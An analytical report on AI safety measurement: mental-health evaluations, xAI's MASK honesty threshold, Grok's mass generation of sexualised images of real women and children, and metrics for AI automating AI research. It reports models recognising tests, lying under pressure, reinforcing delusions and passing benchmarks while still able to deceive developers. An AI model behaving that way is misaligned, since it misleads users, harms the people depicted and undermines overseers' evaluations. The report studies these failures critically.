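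OpenAI has also tried to estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's answers would comply with its harassment policy, so about 1 in 2,100 would not. This method reflects ordinary use much more closely than a collection of hard cases. But the new model supplied only the last answer, so the method, like the fixed conversations, can't show how the model's own earlier answers would affect a conversation. OpenAI uses it mainly to check for large increases in bad behaviour.

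### The newest tests and an outside check

OpenAI again used simulated users to test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and reported better results than for GPT-5.6 Sol on all three topics. It also reported gains on the conversations with hidden intent, which cover self-harm and violence. These conversations are closer to the situation in the Raine case than a direct request is, because the danger becomes clear only from the whole conversation. OpenAI ran them with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

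Later that month OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). The company argues that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and neglected ordinary stress, relationships and worries about other people. Two OpenAI system cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), include both this benchmark and the simulated users. Unlike the Production Benchmarks, MentalHealthBench is open to outsiders, though any developer can also train on it.

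Simulations have a further problem if models can tell them apart from real conversations. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's November system card, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had found such signs in 8.83% of simulated coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Coding is very different from a conversation about suicide, so the figure doesn't show that the mental health scores are too high, but it is a reason to compare them with results from real use.

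In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the whole field. They argue that most safety tests for mental health use small sets of simulated conversations, and that nobody knows how closely their language matches what real users write. They propose studying real conversations instead, and used 20,000 of them. Four of the six researchers work at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot and has an interest in how people test such products.

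The best evidence that the improvement goes beyond OpenAI's own tests is an independent evaluation that Transluce, a research organisation, published on 31 August 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model versions from several developers. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours it scored. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

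OpenAI did not design this test, so fitting to the company's own examples would not easily explain such a large change. Transluce was not entirely independent of the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised data on real use to make the simulations more realistic, and both companies and Google DeepMind gave it special access under legal agreements. Transluce published a template of the agreements, as well as the transcripts, which other researchers can use to check its scoring.

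OpenAI runs its main tests on the model without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, and it expects users to see fewer violations than the tests suggest. Transluce's results also weaken this common defence of low scores. It found that, apart from banners pointing to sources of help, the chatbot apps were not generally safer than the same models accessed directly by software developers.

The remaining failures were mostly in less obvious situations. Recent models still helped with creative writing or role play about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about their own plans. These models would get nearly full marks on a test that measures only whether a model recognises an openly stated crisis.

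## xAI's honesty threshold and Grok's sexualised images

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over a model's behaviour but did not publish the score that would trigger a block. xAI, which makes Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, did publish a threshold. From August 2025, its rule was to deploy a model only if it lied on fewer than half the questions in a benchmark called MASK. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 both met the rule, but neither model's card reports a test of image generation. From late December 2025, Grok produced millions of sexualised images, including altered photos of real women and children.

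### How MASK counts lies

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) has 1,000 questions and tests whether a model reports its beliefs when it has a reason to lie. A belief here is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says the tester first records the model's answer in a situation where lying is advantageous, then asks about the same matter in a separate setting without the pressure, and compares the two answers.

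MASK tries to separate honesty from accuracy by checking a model's answer against what it says in a neutral setting. Suppose a model is told to act as a sales assistant for a phone and never admit a fault, and it wrongly tells a customer that the phone is waterproof. The tester counts this as a lie if the model consistently says in the neutral setting that the phone isn't waterproof. If it gives the same wrong answer there, it has made a mistake but has not lied.

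The dishonesty rate is

share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief × share of those on which it explicitly contradicts that belief.

Questions on which the model has no consistent belief therefore lower the lying rate. A model with consistent beliefs on 80% of the questions would reach 50% only if it lied on 62.5% of those. xAI does not publish the share of questions with consistent beliefs. Evasion doesn't count as lying, so a model that evaded every question would score 0%.

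### A limit of one in two

In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework (xAI, 2025) for models it had not yet begun to develop. It planned to update the draft within three months but took six. In the meantime, it released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025).

The framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August set two numerical conditions for deployment. Models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and their dishonesty rate on MASK had to be below 1 in 2. xAI put the MASK limit under loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct, change or shut down an AI system. The company considered specific scenarios speculative and hard to define, so it decided to measure tendencies that might make them more likely, such as deception and sycophancy. Only deception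 got a threshold, though xAI planned to add more thresholds.

The framework also allowed for exceptions. xAI wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. It gave the sensible example of giving a model with dangerous hacking skills to trusted users who would mostly use it for defence, but the wording does not limit exceptions to such cases.

xAI put the same date on the framework and on the Grok 4 card, which reports a dishonesty rate of 43%. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company chose the limit before or after it saw the result. The later scores come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

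| Model | Date of card | Test and definition of a lie | Dishonesty rate | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | MASK: the model contradicts a consistent belief | 43% | 7 points |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly | 17 November 2025 | Same | 46% | 4 points |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first | 17 November 2025 | Same | 49% | 1 point |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | "Modified version" of MASK, same definition | 27% | 23 points |
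| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | MASK-Rectified: as before, but obvious role-play does not count | 0.67% | No published limit |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | No published limit |

The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 would have failed with about ten more lies in 1,000 questions. Its score of 49% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way on a test of that size, so a different set of similar questions could easily have put it over the limit. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced how often Grok 4.1 lies, although it lied more often than Grok 4. Both can be true if Grok 4.1 would have lied even more without the training, but the card has no score for a version without it.

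On 30 December 2025, xAI replaced the framework but kept the MASK limit (xAI, 2025). The main changes brought the document into line with California's transparency law. xAI adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The August version had focused on events that cause more than 100 deaths or the same financial damage.

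The limit was therefore still in force when xAI published the Grok 4.20 card in April, but the result is harder to interpret. xAI does not explain how it modified MASK, and it compares the new 27% with the 43% it had reported for Grok 4 on the original test, so some of the improvement could come from the modification. xAI gives no result for the version of Grok 4.20 in which several agents work together, because MASK's instructions interfere with those given to each agent. That is a real technical obstacle, but the framework made no exception for it, and readers cannot check whether this version met the limit.

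### MASK-Rectified and the end of the limit

On 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) published another framework, which has no numerical thresholds and does not mention MASK. The company now decides whether a risk is acceptable by judging the evidence as a whole. Two weeks later, in the Grok 4.5 card, xAI described its new dishonesty score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

The new test, MASK-Rectified, uses questions derived from MASK but does not count a false answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a good argument for this exemption, since an actor who claims to be the king of Denmark isn't lying, and a model that plays a character on request may not be deceiving anyone. But the sales assistant in the earlier example is also playing a role, and the customer would still end up with a ruined phone. If many of the questions pressure the model by assigning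 it a role, the exemption could exclude many of the lies MASK was meant to catch.

xAI published neither its rule for recognising obvious role-play nor Grok 4.5's score on the original test. If Grok 4.5 had lied as often as Grok 4.20, the new grading would have had to excuse more than 97% of the lies to produce a score of 0.67%. The true improvement could be large or small. Grok 4.6 then did almost three times worse than Grok 4.5 on the same test. xAI corrected the MASK result in a revision of the Grok 4.6 card five days after its original date, but the list of changes omits the earlier figure.

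### Is a weak limit better than none?

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay published soon after the August framework, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment and that meeting xAI's thresholds is little evidence of safety. The criticism is convincing because a model would need both dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and a tendency to use them against its developer's wishes to escape human control. MASK does not measure the abilities and reveals little about the tendency. A model could mislead customers on instruction and still let its operators shut it down. xAI acknowledged that models may change their behaviour when they recognise a test, so a model that did try to deceive its developer might still answer honestly on MASK.

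Grok 4.20's dishonesty rate, for which xAI had set a limit, was 16 points lower than Grok 4's. The model did worse on two measures for which xAI had no public limit: prompt injection attacks succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4, and the failure rate on a test of explicitly malicious tasks rose from 14% to 30%.

The MASK limit was useful because outsiders could check it. They could see that Grok 4.1 passed by one point, that one version of Grok 4.20 had no score, and that the limit later disappeared. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a rule that rests on overall judgment. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI writes that the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry falls below the framework's safety thresholds, but readers can't verify this because the published framework contains no numbers.

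A loose limit can make a company look more careful than it is, and it gives developers a reason to improve the score without improving the model's behaviour. xAI's limit would have been more useful if the company had set it before knowing the result and applied it to a test that measured the risk more directly. A weak public limit is still better than none, as long as nobody treats passing it as proof that a model is safe.

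### Two estimates of Grok's sexualised images

The Independent reported that Musk's social network X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter real photos with Grok. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or show them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Between then and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

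Their newspaper, the New York Times, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online hate, separately estimated how many of these images were sexualised:

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images posted by Grok | More than 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000 |
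| Method | One AI model identified images of women and another judged whether they were sexual; people checked a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images it sampled as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives the total of about 3 million, with a sampling error of about 30,000 either way. CCDH also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. This estimate is less precise because it is based on only 101 images in the sample, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

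CCDH's definition of a sexualised image affects its totals far more than sampling error does. It counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, in sexual positions, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual, so an ordinary beach picture could count. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not examine the original photos or the users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. Its totals therefore don't measure how many real people were undressed against their will. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X, so support from outside CCDH is useful. A newspaper using a different method also arrived at a figure in the millions.

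### What the cards covered

When the feature launched, the Grok 4.1 card was six weeks old. Neither that card nor the one for Grok 4 mentions image generation or editing. The closest tests used written requests for help with crimes, and xAI's refusal policy for Grok 4 covered child sexual exploitation. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of the requests it should have refused, but later discovered that it had run only the English prompts. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5% or 7%, depending on the version. xAI also listed a filter for child sexual abuse material among Grok 4.1's safeguards, but it published filter results only for biology and chemistry.

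xAI apparently did not intend the two cards to cover the image tool. It presents each as an assessment of a language model, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that the image generator, Aurora, was a separate model paired with Grok. The cards therefore do not show that xAI omitted a test they were meant to include. Nor do they show that it never tested Aurora, since it may have done so privately. But people used both models through the same chatbot, and someone who read that Grok refused almost all harmful requests could easily have assumed that this included requests for images.

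Neither deployment limit would have caught the problem. A model can be perfectly honest and refuse every dangerous biology question while an image tool undresses someone in a photo. xAI gave bioweapons priority because they could do the most harm. That is a fair reason to test for them first, but not to publish nothing about a more common harm, which was foreseeable because other "nudifying" tools already existed.

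In the December framework, xAI cited Grok's presence on X as a way to observe risks and respond quickly. It was referring to the risks the framework covers, mainly malicious use and loss of control. Public monitoring can reveal an unexpected problem, but in this case X left the feature open to all users for ten or eleven days.

### Restrictions, investigations and lawsuits

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikini images but still put women in leotards and one-piece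 swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still create sexual content in private.

On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, people could open the image through its direct link, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

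Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January, and the European Commission opened one too. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the Commission's case will show whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. She writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which overstates the certainty of CCDH's figure. CCDH extrapolated that number, using a definition broad enough to include swimwear. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect at the start of December 2026, the week she wrote.

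In November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's claim that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users. SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary now responsible for Grok, replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that such images have no place on X or in Grok. New Mexico also sued, alleging that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (MadRobot, 2026). These are allegations, not court findings. The cases could reveal what private testing xAI did and who decided that it was enough.

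### Later model cards

xAI has since added a child safety test, but it does not measure the images that Grok's tools produce. In the April 2026 card for Grok 4.20, xAI named Grok Imagine as the tool the model uses to generate images and reported no tests of its output. The Grok 4.5 card introduced a separate score for child safety: the model complied with 0.0% of the requests it should have refused. Grok 4.6 got the same result. Both cards assess models that answer in text, and neither model was yet available on X or in Grok's consumer apps when xAI published its card.

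The two cards also have no separate score for sexualised images of adults, who made up more than 99% of CCDH's estimate. A tester could measure that risk by asking the whole system, including the chatbot, filters and image generator, to undress consenting adults in photos. The score would be the share of attempts that produce a sexualised image. Developers can report on an image tool separately from the chatbot that uses it, as OpenAI does in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

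## Measuring whether AI can do AI research

Developers also set thresholds for how much AI research an AI system can do. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that the company already delegates a growing share of its development work to AI. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a percentage for how much AI contributes to their research, but the two figures, 26% and 46%, measure different things.

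### Thresholds at three developers

If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that safety work may not keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports a related worry at Anthropic that if AI builds the next models, people may not understand how dangerous those models are.

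| Developer and document | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy as rewritten in February 2026 | AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers; for AI research, two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of April 2025, "High" | The same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
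| OpenAI, same document, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google DeepMind, same document, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

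Each company has to decide what evidence would show that a model has crossed its threshold, because none of these thresholds is a test score. The thresholds also differ in size. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is set at a fivefold speedup. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially".

Another drawback of thresholds based on the pace of progress is that a company can confirm a faster pace only after it has happened. Tests of what a model can do should give an earlier warning, and for several years developers relied mainly on those tests.

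### Test suites and METR's time horizon

Automated suites are benchmarks of research tasks scored by a program or an AI grader. OpenAI listed three in its system card for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex. In MLE-bench the model enters past machine learning competitions, in PaperBench it tries to reproduce published AI research, and in OpenAI-Proof Q&A it works on problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects. OpenAI ran reduced versions of the first two, with 30 competitions and 10 papers. On a test of 30 tasks, one extra success raises the score by 3.3 percentage points, so small score differences between models mean little.

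METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on one suite's scoring scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks the model completes half the time. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate instead. METR hired programmers and timed them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One of the tasks, speeding up a program for testing stock-trading strategies, takes a programmer about eight hours.

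METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. It amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 6 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 47 minutes. These two values give a k of about 0.66, and the curve then predicts success on 68% of two-hour tasks and 58% of four-hour tasks. Neither horizon says how long the model itself works, since a model may finish a six-hour task in minutes.

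Which horizon matters depends on how people use the model. A 50% success rate is quite useful if they can easily check its work and discard failures, because at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. Even 80% is low for unattended work, because a project that needs ten such tasks to succeed in a row would succeed only about 11% of the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. By June 2026 the doubling time had fallen to roughly four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The word "Software" in the new title fairly narrows the claim, because success at programming tasks with clear goals is weaker evidence about choosing research questions. With the horizon growing this fast,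 METR has to find longer tasks and pay people to complete them, and each new model leaves fewer tasks that are hard enough. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### From tests to staff judgment

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Its system card of February 2026 states that the model had saturated most of the automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. At the time, the threshold was the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools and software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three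 months.

Anthropic gave saturation as its reason for relying on judgment, and it's a good reason. OpenAI gives another in its September post: simple counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, while measures closer to real research progress are hard to develop and validate. Employees also see the model fail at tasks nobody has turned into a test, such as deciding whether to spend another week on a surprising result.

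But 16 people are very few for a decision of this importance. Even if they were a random sample of the staff, a result of 0 out of 16 would be compatible with up to about 17% of all staff answering yes. They estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, so they either used it or judged its effect very differently. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

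People are poor judges of how much AI tools speed up their work. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report for February 2026, which also used an internal survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks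 from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. In its next survey, Anthropic asked more people, but the questions were about output, not about replacing a researcher. According to the website VibeCodeHQ, Anthropic polled 130 employees in March 2026, and their median estimate was that its best models let them produce about four times as much. Another site, Tokenfeed, reports that Anthropic believes the true figure is somewhat lower.

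Even an exact figure for productivity would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments to run. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold gain in the speed of people's work would be enough. (Redwood is a non-profit that studies AI safety.)

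The disagreement over how large a productivity gain is needed to double progress matters more than the survey's precision. A common simplification is that progress rises as a fixed power of productivity. Under that assumption, a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3 if doubling it takes a 40-fold gain, and by a factor of 1.8 if doubling it takes a fivefold gain. The same survey answers can therefore put the company far from its threshold or close to it.

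### Counting code

Measuring the share of code written by AI doesn't require opinions, and a company can do it every day. VibeCodeHQ reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code as engineers had between 2021 and 2025.

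According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic accepts that lines of code are an imperfect measure and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may write longer code than a person would, or code for minor features that nobody would have bothered with before. People can also still be making most of the decisions when a model writes nearly all the code.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, examines what can be inferred about research from the eightfold rise in code. He considers a project that takes equal amounts of coding and other work, neither of which can replace the other. If AI made coding instant, each project would take half as long, so the team could finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code. An eightfold rise is impossible on these assumptions, so either engineers now write more code per project, or coding can partly replace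 other work, for example when it is easier to build three versions than to decide on one. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

### The 26% and 46% estimates

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to measure who directs AI research. Anthropic used its own models as raters and estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Wheatley says AI that leads, rather than collaborates with people, makes more of the important decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

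OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October, agents completed 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, counting only tasks completed without human intervention. The rate in March was 23%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

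In the table, the grader and exclusions for OpenAI's estimate are those the company described in September for the same kind of measurement.

| Measure | Denominator | Grader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated suites | All tasks in the suite | A program or an AI model | Work without an answer that can be checked |
| Opus 4.6 survey | 16 employees | The employees | The views of all other staff |
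| Share of code | Code merged into production | A count of code by author | Decisions, and code that nobody merged |
| METR's time horizon | METR's timed tasks, mostly software | Mostly automatic checks | Open-ended research |
| Anthropic's 26% | The company's AI research and development in August | Claude models | Work in which Claude helped but did not lead |
| OpenAI's 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks given to agents in October | An AI agent that looks for evidence of the outcome | Tasks with an uncertain outcome, and everything people did not delegate |

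OpenAI's measure can't be compared with one based on all research work, if only because OpenAI's denominator includes only the tasks given to agents. For example, a company might have 1,000 research tasks of equal size in a month, with staff giving 300 to agents and doing the rest themselves. If the agents completed 46% of the 300, OpenAI's method would give 46%, although the 138 completed tasks would be only about 14% of all the work.

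The numerators differ as well. An agent that carries out a precise three-hour assignment counts as a success for OpenAI, although a person made every important decision. An agent that runs a project for a week and needs one correction might count as leading under Anthropic's definition, but it would fail OpenAI's test. So the two figures don't show which company has automated more of its research, even though both companies drew on the same list of more than sixty research tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI.

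OpenAI's exclusion of uncertain outcomes could also affect the measured success rate. If 20% of tasks had no clear outcome, the true rate would be between 37% (if all of those had failed) and 57% (if all had succeeded). Exploratory work probably has unclear outcomes more often than bug fixes do, so excluding them weights the measure towards well-defined tasks.

In both cases an AI system grades the work, and it can grade far more than people could. But the graders may share blind spots with the agents they grade. Having people grade a sample of the same work would show the size and direction of the graders' error.

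OpenAI's estimate is still valuable because it covers real work. METR's curve for GPT-5.3-Codex predicts success on 58% to 68% of tasks between two and four hours long. In March, a month after the model's release, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks of that length unaided. Some of the gap may arise because OpenAI estimates how long a person would need, while METR measures it. OpenAI's staff were also probably using several models. But a difference this large suggests that success on tidy tasks overstates what agents can do alone in a working laboratory.

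### How the mix of tasks changes the result

OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs and 25% of those involving writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Because these rates are so far apart, an overall success rate depends heavily on what people ask the agents to do.

Suppose that staff delegate only these two kinds of task:

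| Share of monitoring tasks | Share of serving-code tasks | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25% = 68% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% = 36% |

The agents are equally capable in both rows. A company could report a rise from 36% to 68% without improving its models if its staff started delegating more monitoring.

OpenAI's mix of tasks has been changing. In September, the company reported that its researchers' use of agents had grown in every category since January, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. Some of the rise from 23% to 46% may therefore reflect easier assignments. In the two-task example, though, the change in mix could not explain the whole rise, because at October's rates even a month with no monitoring would give 25%, which is above March's figure. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as they come to trust agents,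 and the success rate could then stall while the agents improve.

OpenAI could separate the two effects by recalculating October's rate with March's mix of tasks. Publishing the number of tasks in each category would let outsiders do the same calculation. Without that, the category rates are more informative than the overall figure, and a manager can use them to see that agents are ready to watch a training run but not to rewrite the serving system. News coverage tends to lose such details. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gave both category rates, but the page's title gives 46% as the share of "multi-hour research tasks" that agents finished, which would include the longer tasks they completed only 35% of the time.

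### Reasons to want a high or a low number

A high figure makes a company look ahead of its rivals. Anthropic reported a more recent code share, over 90% for September 2026, in a securities filing the following month, where investors would see it. OpenAI cited its measurements as proof that it had met its public goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for that, but many people who read only the word "intern" would expect more independence.

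High figures can also support a political argument. Anthropic published its estimate days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to slow down together, and Wheatley presents the measurements as part of that plan. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's first figures came out alongside a call by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Someone who believes that AI research is speeding up dangerously has a reason to publish evidence of it, and may be less inclined to look for flaws in that evidence.

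A low figure helps a company stay below its thresholds and avoid the safeguards that crossing them would trigger, which can slow development. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted work on it to more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, so the total barely changed, but work on the company's most advanced model slowed. A finding that a model had crossed the threshold for AI research could have similar effects.

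The two incentives apply to different numbers, so they don't cancel out. A company can be cautious about the overall pace of research, which triggers requirements, and still advertise the share of code that AI writes, since that doesn't trigger any. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI adjusted its figures for either reason, and both have published unflattering or inconvenient results.

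The overall pace is therefore the most consequential number. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its threshold is roughly twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.

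If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier pace, just under a doubling. Applying the same 80% to the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.6 times, so the estimate can't show whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace. METR also used Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, while the company's policy refers to 2018 to 2024.

Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since rivals could use details of how AI accelerates research. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

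## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

Developers chose most of the measures described so far. A government evaluator has no model to sell, but it still chooses what to test, and it may want its own country's companies to do well. On 30 September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. It found the American models ahead in performance, cost and security. The security findings are more reliable than the cost finding, which CAISI's own figures for a newer DeepSeek model reversed seven months later.

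### Who asked for the comparison

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI must also assess security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' AI.

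Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a national victory. He called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said that "American AI dominates" and described reliance on foreign AI as dangerous. The evaluators, however, described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

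*U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, published by Tom's Hardware, notes that NIST's job includes helping American industry compete. CAISI therefore had an institutional reason to welcome this result. That justifies examining its choices, but it isn't evidence that anyone altered a score.

### What CAISI measured

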